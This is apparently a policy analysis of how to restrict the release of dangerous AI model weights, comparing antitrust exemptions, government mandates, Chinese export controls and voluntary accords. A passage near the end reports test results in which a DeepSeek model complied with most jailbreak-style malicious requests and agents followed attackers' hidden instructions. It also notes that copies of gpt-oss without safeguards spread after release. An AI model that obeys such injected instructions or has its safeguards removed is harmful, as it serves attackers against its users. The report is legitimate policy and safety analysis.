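The signatories would control chokepoints too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run large cloud services, and Z.ai offers its models through Amazon's, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). If those three signed an agreement, they could refuse to host any model above the threshold, no matter who published it. They could also refuse to sell closed models to customers who publish dangerous weights.

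Amazon can normally decide by itself what to host. If competitors agree to cut off another company, antitrust lawyers call this a group boycott, and courts have often condemned such boycotts under the per se rule. The 1990 television exemption expressly excluded boycotts, but the Schiff-Banks bill has no such exclusion for agreements that limit release.

An agreement to withhold weights can hardly avoid resembling a boycott, because it fails if an outsider keeps publishing, which gives members a reason to pressure outsiders. An outsider normally helps a cartel's customers by offering what the cartel holds back, but here what it offers might include help with a pathogen. Pressure on the outsider would make the agreement both more effective and more dangerous to competition, because it would cut off another source of what the members withhold.

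A court could distinguish the two cases by looking at what the outsider has to do to regain its hosting. The signatories could reasonably claim that safety is their purpose if the outsider can return as soon as its model passes an independent laboratory's tests, but not if it has to join the agreement, pay a fee or stop publishing altogether. A government order to the cloud companies would avoid the antitrust problem, and the excluded developer could challenge the officials who issued it.

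Licence terms would apply less pressure. A signatory could publish its less capable models on condition that nobody adds dangerous biological knowledge to them. Companies with lawyers would probably comply, but the condition would do little to deter someone already planning a serious crime.

### The burden on small developers

A restriction would harm small open-weight developers in ways it would not harm their larger competitors. Brookings notes that investment in such companies is far below investment in OpenAI and Anthropic. A six-month delay that would make OpenAI miss one product launch could use up a start-up's remaining money. A company that makes its money by hosting or adapting its own open model can't easily switch to selling a closed one, because its customers wanted a model they could download.

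Like the start-up in the earlier example, developers that build on other people's weights would be stuck with older models. Brookings adds that open models let anyone build a harness, the software around a model that equips it for a particular task. Developers of closed models build only a limited number of harnesses.

Small models, like one that steers the search-and-rescue drone in Brookings' example, should fall well below a sensible threshold. The harder cases are companies that need the strongest model available and can't send their data elsewhere. An antitrust exemption would help these companies only if the signatories chose to consider them, while under a government mandate Congress could require officials to consider them.

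### Would users simply move to foreign models?

Brookings argues that rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed developers at home and cede leadership in open models to other countries. If that happened, the dangerous weights would still be available, so Americans would lose some control over the technology without becoming much safer.

According to Lawfare, the day after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could download it anywhere. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Both models must have been in preparation before the order, so their timing shows only that alternatives to Anthropic's models existed. The order also concerned closed models, not the release of weights.

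Usage figures are better evidence that alternatives to American models matter. According to the National Law Review, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 through OpenRouter, a large service that connects users to many models. But the United States had no mandate against weight release when Chinese developers won those users. Price and American companies' own reluctance to publish weights are more likely explanations for the shift than government restrictions.

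The objection is strongest when an equally capable foreign model is already available, because a mandate that withheld a comparable American model would inconvenience users without protecting anyone. It is much weaker for a new ability that no published model has, since users can't get it elsewhere until another developer publishes a model that does. Officials could therefore compare each model with the best published weights before restricting it, but they would have to account for each release raising the baseline for the next.

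A threshold limited to dangerous models would also affect far fewer users than Brookings fears. Most businesses want a cheap model that is good at ordinary work, and American companies could keep publishing those. They would lose customers to Chinese companies mainly in fields such as software security, where useful abilities are hard to separate from dangerous ones.

### Might China limit releases itself?

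An American mandate cannot stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. Webster thinks the Chinese government certainly could, and infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged "open source and openness" but also called for security and controllability. Webster concluded in August that the government had not decided how to balance the two.

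He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the authorities already monitor Chinese internet users closely. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger. If he is right, Beijing might stop tolerating weight releases once models reach about the level of hacking ability that worries Washington.

On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed requiring export licences for the weights and other core technology of the most advanced models. The proposal would cover any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or ranks in the global top ten on certain measures. According to the Straits Times, the commerce ministry cited the danger of non-state actors misusing AI to attack critical infrastructure.

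The second test would have an immediate effect. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. According to Reuters, Z.ai designed its delayed GLM-5.5 with about three trillion parameters, so it would probably qualify too.

However, the draft has looser rules for open releases. It exempts technology that is already public, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that open-source exports may get automatic authorisation. A company might therefore need a full licence to install its model on a foreign customer's servers but only automatic authorisation to publish it worldwide. The American AI Diffusion rule had a similar gap. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives developers a reason to rush to release large models before the rule becomes final.

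According to ChinaTalk, Beijing's controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. If so, they would be an unreliable substitute for a safety threshold, because Beijing might block a valuable but harmless model and permit a small, dangerous one. Size and ranking are poor measures of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

One part, in force since 16 October, requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies, including permission for foreigners to use model weights, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The law firm warns that companies can't yet rely on the easier treatment for open-source releases. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing weights.

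The licensing rules were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads them as Beijing showing that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now. If Beijing started refusing licences, Moonshot and Alibaba would probably be affected first, because they already have models above the size limit. DeepSeek could keep publishing until its models grew past two trillion parameters or ranked in one of the top tens.

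## Which route would last through a change of government or of commercial incentives?

If a restriction lapses briefly, weights published in that time stay public after it resumes. How long a restriction has to last depends on the danger. A few months may be enough if the concern is one model's hacking abilities, while a restriction aimed at new pathogens might have to last for years. The power to restrict later models has to last longer than any single restriction.

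### How easily can a government undo its own limits?

An order to one company is the easiest to undo, because the department that sent it can withdraw it, as the Commerce Department did with its June 2026 order to Anthropic. An executive order lasts until a president signs another one revoking it. President Trump did this to his predecessor's main order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

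An agency rule should be harder to undo, because an agency normally has to propose a repeal, take comments and give reasons. These steps did little to protect the AI Diffusion rule, partly because agencies can change export rules without taking comments. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before the administration changed. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it, so companies could ignore it before any formal repeal.

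The withdrawal did not lift any limit on releasing weights, because the rule had exempted published weights. It is also an extreme case, because an outgoing administration had issued the rule in its last week. A rule that companies had followed for several years would probably have more defenders.

The next reversal happened without an election. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, as Lau and colleagues recount. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of frontier models. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, yet within ten days the Commerce Department used its export powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. A developer planning a 2027 release therefore can't safely predict the rules from which party is in power.

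A statute is the hardest to undo, because repeal takes both chambers of Congress and either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto. But a president can let a statute go unused. The FRONTIER Act would allow but not require the Secretary of Commerce to stop a release, so a Secretary who disliked the power could decline to use it. Even a flat prohibition depends on enforcement. In 2024 Congress banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, but for most of 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the ban.

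Government inaction would have even more effect under the American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November 2026 by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before their initial release. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations to release the model, but they could go ahead if the government missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An administration that opposed the law could defeat it by assigning too few reviewers to meet the deadline.

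### What the November elections changed

From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They will control the agenda in both chambers and can pass bills in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate most bills need 60 votes to end debate, and Trump can veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would be up to 31 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees openings where both parties are interested, but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

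The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. It had not passed by early December, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress unless it passes in the next few weeks. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting, add audits for AI systems that help build new models, and override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one.

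Losing Obernolte would make the bill less durable as well as harder to pass. Trump would have less reason to sign it, and if a Democratic president signed it later, the next Republican majority would have less reason to keep it. The change on state law would help limits last, because a stricter state limit on weight release could stay in force if Washington repealed the Act or stopped enforcing it. States may well pass such limits, since Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans and will now hold 30.

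A law that both parties wrote would probably last longest. In September, Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were reportedly working together on an AI safety bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Republicans have since lost their majority in the elections.

The elections' effect on the prospects for an antitrust exemption is harder to judge. Congress had not enacted one by early December. The Schiff-Banks bill's Democratic sponsors will be in the majority if they reintroduce it, but many new members campaigned on restraining AI companies and may not want to start by exempting those companies from antitrust law.

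### An antitrust exemption that lapsed twice

An antitrust exemption can lapse even though it forces nobody to do anything and large companies like it, which might seem to make it politically safer than a mandate. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 had both advantages, and Congress let it lapse twice.

The Act's antitrust clause, printed on GovInfo, lets private entities warn each other about cyberattacks and help each other stop them without violating antitrust law. Other clauses shield companies from lawsuits over the sharing and keep the shared information out of public records. The table shows how long these protections have lasted. Its lapse dates are from Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which takes them from government guidance.

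| Dates | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force for its original term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| To 30 January 2026 | Extended by the bill that ended the shutdown |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| To 30 September 2026 | Extended in a spending bill |
| To 11 December 2026 | Extended in a stopgap spending bill signed on 2 September |

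Few people opposed the Act itself. The Trump administration wanted to extend it for another ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Touts 10-Year Extension of Cybersecurity Law* (2026). The House included an extension through 2035 in its version of the defence bill, and 35 business associations asked the negotiators to keep it, as MeriTalk reported.

The Senate's version has no such extension, and the main obstacle there has been Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the homeland security committee. He would support a long renewal only with new limits on the federal cybersecurity agency, whose past work on disinformation he considers a threat to free speech, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). So an antitrust protection that the President, the House and much of American business supported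 has depended on a dispute about social media. Paul will lose the chair when the Democrats take over in January, which may end the standoff.

In early December Congress had still not decided what would happen after the 11th. Negotiators were discussing a stopgap spending bill that would last until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. All three earlier extensions of the Act came in funding bills, so another short extension seemed the most likely result, though a third lapse and the ten-year extension were still possible.

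The lapses appear to have done little damage. According to Bureaucracy Times, Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen sharing change much without a long-term extension. Computer Weekly also judged that the first lapse had a limited effect. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warns that private exchange of threat information and the market for security services may collapse without the Act. That hasn't happened, but one lapse lasted six weeks and the other three days, which is too short to rule out a collapse.

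When the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed, companies could fall back on the antitrust agencies' 2014 statement about sharing cyber threat information. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) pointed them to it. Developers that had agreed to withhold weights would have no similar statement to rely on, so this example is weak reassurance for such an agreement.

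### What happens to an agreement when its exemption ends

The 2015 Act's expiry clause, also on GovInfo, keeps the protections in place for anything companies did before the Act expired. Mayer Brown explains that only exchanges up to 30 September 2025 stayed protected.

A company that shares warnings can stop on the day the law lapses and start again when Congress renews it. An agreement to withhold weights is harder to interrupt, because the developers carry it out every day by not publishing. If Congress repealed the exemption four months into the four developers' six-month agreement in the earlier example, and the repeal included a clause like the 2015 Act's, the first four months would stay protected but the last two would not. Without such a clause, the start-up could argue that the developers had lost their defence for the whole period. A court might be reluctant to punish conduct that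 was lawful at the time, but the developers' lawyers could not promise them that outcome.

The lawyers would probably tell the four to end the agreement in writing and stop discussing releases. Each could still decide on its own to withhold its weights, but if all four kept to the old terms, the start-up could claim that the agreement had continued in secret. Publishing weights would be the clearest proof that a developer had left, so the two open-weight developers would have a legal reason as well as a commercial one to release their models.

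Even a three-day lapse, as long as the second one in the cyber law, would give a company time to release its weights. Congress can restore protection retroactively, and Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the February 2026 renewal as reaching back to the original expiry date. Retroactive protection helps a company that took the legal risk of continuing to withhold weights under the agreement, but it cannot recall weights that a more cautious company published after its lawyers told it to stop withholding them jointly.

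The Schiff-Banks bill has no expiry date, so only a repeal would cause these problems. If Congress wanted an expiry date to force itself to review the law, it could close the exemption to new agreements on that date and protect existing ones until they ended by their own terms. The bill borrows its definition of antitrust law from the cyber law. A court would probably still apply that definition if the cyber law expired permanently, but Congress could remove the doubt by copying the definition into the bill.

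### How an agreement fails from within

An agreement can also end without a change in the law if a signatory decides it would earn more by publishing its weights. Economists study this kind of decision as a repeated game, in which the same firms choose in every period and can react to each other's earlier choices.

Suppose a developer earns *R* in each period in which everyone complies. If it breaks the agreement, it earns a larger amount, *T*, in that period. The agreement then collapses, and the developer earns *P*, which is less than *R*, in each later period. The developer's discount factor, *δ*, is the value today of one dollar of profit in the next period. It might be 0.95 for a patient, well-funded company, but it is much lower for one that may run out of money.

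Complying for ever is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*). Breaking the agreement is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). The developer complies if complying is worth at least as much, which simplifies to:

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1. The developer complies if its discount factor is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.95, complying is worth 60 and breaking the agreement is worth 24, so the agreement looks very secure.

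The calculation changes if a developer outside the agreement has a 50% chance in each period of publishing a comparable model, which would make the agreement pointless. This example assumes that after such a release the signatory earns the same whether or not it had complied. The signatory therefore gives future periods half as much weight, and its discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.475. Complying is then worth about 5.7 and breaking the agreement about 5.9, so the signatory publishes its own model.

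| Illustrative case | Discount factor needed | Developer's discount factor | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outsider | 0.50 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Outsider with a 50% chance of publishing | 0.50 | 0.475 | No |
| Same outsider, but breaking the agreement costs a penalty of 1 | 0.33 | 0.475 | Yes |
| No outsider, but *T* rises to 8 and the developer is short of money | 0.71 | 0.60 | No |

The outsider's 50% chance of publishing in each period is only just high enough to make the signatory stop complying. If the chance were below about 47%, the signatory would still comply. But 50% is plausible if a period is six months, since open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months.

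A modest penalty could keep developers from breaking the agreement if a court would enforce it. Courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that violate antitrust law, so the penalty would depend on the exemption. Repealing the exemption would therefore make breaking the agreement more profitable and give developers a legal reason to publish their weights.

The last row of the table covers commercial pressure. An open-weight developer that is losing customers gains more from a popular release, and one that needs to raise money soon can't wait for the benefits of withholding its weights. Closed developers would comply in all four cases, because they gain little or nothing by publishing their weights. The agreement could therefore look stable until an open-weight developer had to decide whether to comply.

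The model probably overstates how stable an agreement on weights would be, because it assumes that when one developer breaks the agreement, the others stop complying and so reduce its profits. Members of a price-fixing cartel can do this by cutting their prices, and they can raise them again later. Developers would have to do it by publishing dangerous models of their own. Responsible developers might refuse, and closed ones would not want to, so a developer considering publication would have less to fear. The signatories also could not restore the agreement afterwards, at least for the abilities that had become public.

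### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's stated reason was that if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

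The company is describing the outsider problem from the model, which it faced itself. Its reason is also commercially convenient, but that doesn't make it wrong. If a company known for its caution would not keep a costly promise that didn't bind its rivals, it is hard to expect a developer that depends on publishing weights to keep one.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge is less damaging to the case for an exempt agreement than to the case for voluntary promises. Anthropic made the pledge alone and could rewrite it alone, whereas a company that broke a contract might owe a penalty. An agreement would also remove Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the pledge, to the extent that it covered the rivals Anthropic was worried about. It would not cover Moonshot or DeepSeek, the rivals that matter most for weights. The pledge also concerned developing models rather than publishing their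 weights. Anthropic has never published its best models' weights, so its record doesn't show whether it would keep a promise to withhold them when publishing was profitable.

### When durability is a fault

A restriction that is hard to undo is a disadvantage if its threshold is wrong. The 2015 cyber law has become dated in a decade. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI, and that its definitions don't explicitly cover industrial control systems or devices such as home routers, though attackers have targeted both. The House's ten-year extension would add a definition of AI. The old definitions stayed in place while Congress argued over the expiry date.

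A capability threshold would go out of date much faster. Strong Chinese models already fall below the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, which only Congress could lower. A private threshold can also last too long. The Schiff-Banks bill would allow a permanent agreement, and signatories that sell closed models would have little reason to renegotiate it after software companies had fixed the flaws that made a model dangerous. The agreement would continue to burden the start-up and its customers even though the danger had passed.

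The Congressional Research Service describes a choice for the cyber law between short extensions, which give Congress time to see how the law works, and long ones, which give companies certainty. A statute on weights could offer some of both benefits by making the power to restrict release permanent and letting officials set the threshold and revise it as tests improve. The threshold would then be only as durable as an agency rule, and a new administration could abandon it as quickly as BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion rule.

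## Can the two routes be combined?

Congress could pair a mandate with an antitrust exemption, or build parts of one into the other. The White House has also tried a voluntary accord, which uses neither. The table shows how four designs would apply to the release of weights.

| Design | Who sets the threshold | Who has to obey it | Weakness it repairs | Weakness it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary exemption, then a mandate | The signatories, then officials | The signatories, then every covered American developer | No joint restraint while Congress debates a mandate | A risky handover, and perhaps less pressure for the mandate |
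| Public duty with privately drafted standards | An industry body proposes it and an agency approves it | Every covered American developer | Officials' limited expertise, and developers that would never sign | Slow approval, and a drafting body that large firms may dominate |
| Exemption with conditions | The signatories, within limits that officials approve | The signatories | Secrecy and capture | Fewer developers may want to sign |
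| Voluntary accord | Whoever drafts it, though the White House accord sets none | Nobody, legally | The wait for a statute | No enforcement and no antitrust protection |

### An exemption that ends when a mandate begins

Congress could pass an exemption like the one in the Schiff-Banks bill and end it when a mandate takes effect. The four developers in the earlier example could then withhold dangerous weights together while Congress debated the FRONTIER Act.

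Congress would have to define "takes effect" carefully, because a president can sign a mandate long before anyone is ready to enforce it. The blogger thezvi raised this problem in *AI #179 Part 2* after a first look at the FRONTIER Act. If the new Under Secretary had no interest in enforcement, or the enforcement system wasn't ready, nobody else could step in, because the bill overrides state law. An exemption that ended when the mandate was signed might force the four developers to drop their agreement before officials could replace it. It would be safer to keep the exemption until the agency had published its first threshold and had staff to enforce it.

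The agreement might also delay the mandate, because legislators could tell themselves that the companies had the problem in hand. Suppose the expected number of dangerous releases per month is *h* with no restraint, *a* under the agreement and *m* under a mandate, and that the mandate would arrive in *T* months if there were no agreement. If the agreement delays the mandate by *D* months, it reduces the total number of dangerous releases only if:

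*D* < *T*(*h* − *a*)/(*a* − *m*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mandate is 12 months away and the rate is 0.04 with neither measure, 0.03 under the agreement and 0.01 under the mandate. The agreement then does more harm than good if it delays the mandate by more than six months. If more open-weight developers signed and the rate under the agreement fell to 0.02, the agreement would be worth having even if it delayed the mandate by almost two years. An agreement among closed developers alone would hardly change the rate, so almost any delay would be too long.

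Precedents are mixed on whether a private agreement delays legislation. In 1997 key members of Congress promised not to pursue new laws on television content for three years, in return for better ratings labels. This is fairly direct evidence that a private concession can delay a mandate. The antitrust agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity did not stop Congress from legislating the following year, but that law gave companies protection they wanted rather than imposing a duty on them.

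The companies' lobbying would probably depend on what they sell. Closed developers would have little reason to want officials to replace a threshold they had helped to choose. Open-weight signatories would be losing users to developers that hadn't signed, so they would have a strong reason to ask Congress to bind everyone. A fixed end date would give closed developers a reason too, since they would lose their protection if Congress did nothing. But if Congress missed the date, the agreement could collapse with no mandate to replace it.

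Hanley and Rao oppose an exemption and offer their structure for safety talks as a stopgap until the federal government has better leadership. Talks alone would probably relieve less of the pressure for a mandate than an exempt agreement would. Developers could use the talks to agree on a common test, but they would risk antitrust liability if they promised one another to withhold the weights of a model that failed it.

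### Private drafting under public supervision

American brokers already work under rules that their industry helps to write and the government approves. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that nearly every firm selling securities to the American public has to join. FINRA drafts rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. It generally has to submit each proposed rule to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, which publishes the proposal, takes comments and decides whether to approve it. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

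Under a combined approach, a body of developers would draft the test for model weights and the threshold score, and the Commerce Department would approve or reject them. Once approved, the threshold would bind American start-ups even if they had voted against it or never attended a meeting. The draft would draw on developers' technical knowledge, and start-ups that depend on open weights could comment before the rule took effect.

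Supervision has to be real for this to work. Courts have explained what that means mostly in cases about state governments, which can shield private restraints from federal antitrust law only if they supervise them actively. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), practising dentists controlled a state board that had ordered people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to protect the board and listed what a supervisor must do:

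- It must review the substance of the decision, and not only the procedure that led to it.
- It must have the power to veto or modify the decision.
- It must actually use its judgement, since the mere possibility of review is not enough.
- It must not be an active participant in the market itself.

An earlier case, *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance Co.* (1992), involved insurance rates that took effect unless state officials objected within a set time. The Court held that this was not active supervision, because officials had barely looked at some of the rates. A Commerce official who let a biology score take effect because 30 days had passed would not be actively supervising either. The official would need to ask why the score was 60 and not 70, and whether a narrower rule would be enough.

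These cases do not limit Congress, which could exempt an unsupervised agreement from antitrust law, as the Schiff-Banks bill would. But the Constitution limits how much power a private body can hold. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because Alpine was likely to show that a private body could not exercise that power alone. By the same reasoning, an industry body might need Commerce to issue or confirm an order before it could stop a weight release.

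The SEC's timetable would be too slow for a model due out in three weeks. The SEC normally has 45 days after publishing a proposal to decide on it, and a contested proposal can take 240. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* quotes the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, predicting that an AI regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" finishing its process. He exaggerates, but the worry is reasonable. Securities law partly addresses it by letting the SEC put a rule into effect at once when investors need protection and take comments later. Congress could allow the same for tightening a threshold and require the full procedure for loosening one.

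Members can influence such a body in their own favor, as they did with FINRA's predecessor, the dealers' association that ran the Nasdaq market and was supposed to police it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted many popular stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to police the market, and the dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle private antitrust suits. The SEC acted only after outsiders had found the pattern in public data, so a body that sets thresholds for weights should publish enough of its test results for outsiders to check them.

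FINRA's rules now give representatives of the public more board seats than the industry has, and reserve some industry seats for small firms. Similar rules would help an AI body, but its members would be more divided than brokers are, because a closed developer can gain from a strict threshold that ruins an open-weight one.

The government may also have less need to delegate here than in securities regulation. FINRA oversees roughly 3,000 firms, far more than a small federal office could inspect. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for mandatory government testing, pointed out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. More companies than that publish weights, but there are still few enough for officials to test their strongest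 models directly if Congress paid for the staff.

### An exemption with conditions

If Congress preferred an exemption, it could attach conditions that answer some of the objections to private agreements. Felstead suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to allow joint restrictions on output if they demonstrably reduced a risk and came from a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process". He was writing about pauses in development, but the conditions suit agreements to limit the release of weights at least as well.

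If the government had to approve an agreement, someone outside the industry could ask whether a less restrictive one would work, as the Attorney General must under the Defense Production Act. Approval need not take long if officials approved the test and the score in advance. With public reporting, the start-up could learn of an agreement before it lost a promised model.

PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies wonder whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms. Giving open-source developers seats would respond to that concern. Open-weight developers would argue for a higher score and closed developers often for a lower one, so a score that both accepted would be hard to dismiss as a plot against competitors. It might still be too high, because every participant would have a commercial interest. Nobody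 would represent the people whom a pathogen might kill, so the public needs seats too.

An expiry date would force Congress or an agency to review the agreement. But the danger from published weights doesn't expire, so officials should be able to renew a restriction when a new test still supports it.

Each condition attached to the antitrust exemption makes it less attractive to the firms that have to use it. That may not matter much for closed developers, since they withhold their weights anyway. It is more likely to matter for open-weight developers, who already give up more by signing and whose participation the agreement needs.

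### Publishing weights as the price of an exemption

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute scholars Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed a different condition. A company that claimed an antitrust exemption would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk tests. The exemption would cover cooperation on security, including measures against distillation. They describe it as valuable and say the public should get something in return.

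They begin by arguing that irregular American releases lead businesses to build on Chinese models. Chinese licences are also more permissive. Among published models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese ones carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. Regular American releases would also lower prices by giving hosting companies more to compete over.

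The scholars also argue that Chinese models are less safe to use. In 2025 American government testers found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used common tricks to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models they tested. Agents built on DeepSeek models were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, resisted these hidden instructions at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the study.

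The hijacking result is good evidence that an honest business would be safer with an American open model. We can infer much less about terrorists from the 94% figure, because they can strip the refusals out of an American model too. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards appeared after its release, although OpenAI had delayed the release for extra safety tests.

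The main objection is that the condition could increase the risk the exemption is supposed to reduce. The scholars accept that each release would have to be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developer's intellectual property. They think releases can meet all three requirements, but only within a narrow range. In software security there may be no such range, because a model that beats the best published one at finding flaws for defenders will usually also beat it at finding them for attackers. Each release would also raise the level the next Chinese developer had to match.

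A schedule would make this worse if it put pressure on the testers, because a company facing a deadline, and perhaps the loss of its antitrust protection, would want its model to pass. The duty could also undercut the purpose of the exemption, since rivals could train on a published model's answers and the developer couldn't stop them by blocking their accounts.

Some of these problems could be fixed. The schedule could set dates for tests, and a company whose model failed could still comply by publishing a weaker one. The tests could require that a model be no better at biology or hacking than the best weights already available, while allowing it to be much better at ordinary work. *Position* (2025) proposes a narrower requirement, that frontier companies release small "analog" models. These would be useful to researchers and much less dangerous to publish, but few businesses would choose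 them over Kimi K3, so they would not achieve what the Manhattan Institute wants.

The trade would best answer the charge of capture if Congress applied it to agreements to withhold weights. Closed developers could then agree to keep dangerous weights private only if they gave their customers a free alternative to their own products. A company using safety as an excuse would find that expensive, but a sincere one might too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Amodei objects to the loss of control that comes with release. Anthropic might therefore forgo the exemption, and the duty would then not apply to it.

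Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, also wants the United States to make developing safer open-weight models a national priority. Congress could fund these models with public money, which would let a company join an agreement to limit the release of dangerous weights without taking on a duty to publish others.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a one-page accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

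Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no common testing method. The accord's text does say it may make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

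None of the commitments in these accounts is about publishing weights. The closest is the promise to monitor models "during training and deployment", which a developer cannot keep for copies running on other people's computers. That might be a reason not to publish a dangerous model, but the accord does not state this or set a capability threshold.

On 3 December officials met the six companies and announced dates, which CNA (2026) reported:

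- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. They don't mention weights either, and missing one carries no penalty.

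A similar accord on weights would need no vote in Congress, and at least four of the six signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, have published weights. But the White House could not protect the companies from an antitrust suit. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to keep petrol prices up. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave no immunity, because Congress had set a procedure for obtaining immunity and the companies hadn't followed it. If the six used their regular meetings to agree not to publish the weights of any model above a certain score, a plaintiff could argue that White House approval gave them no immunity either. Separate promises to the government would be safer, if each company decided for itself.

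Companies may also lose interest when the government changes. The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments in 2023, and said in its announcement that companies should release model weights only intentionally and after considering the security risks. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments. Only some said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*).

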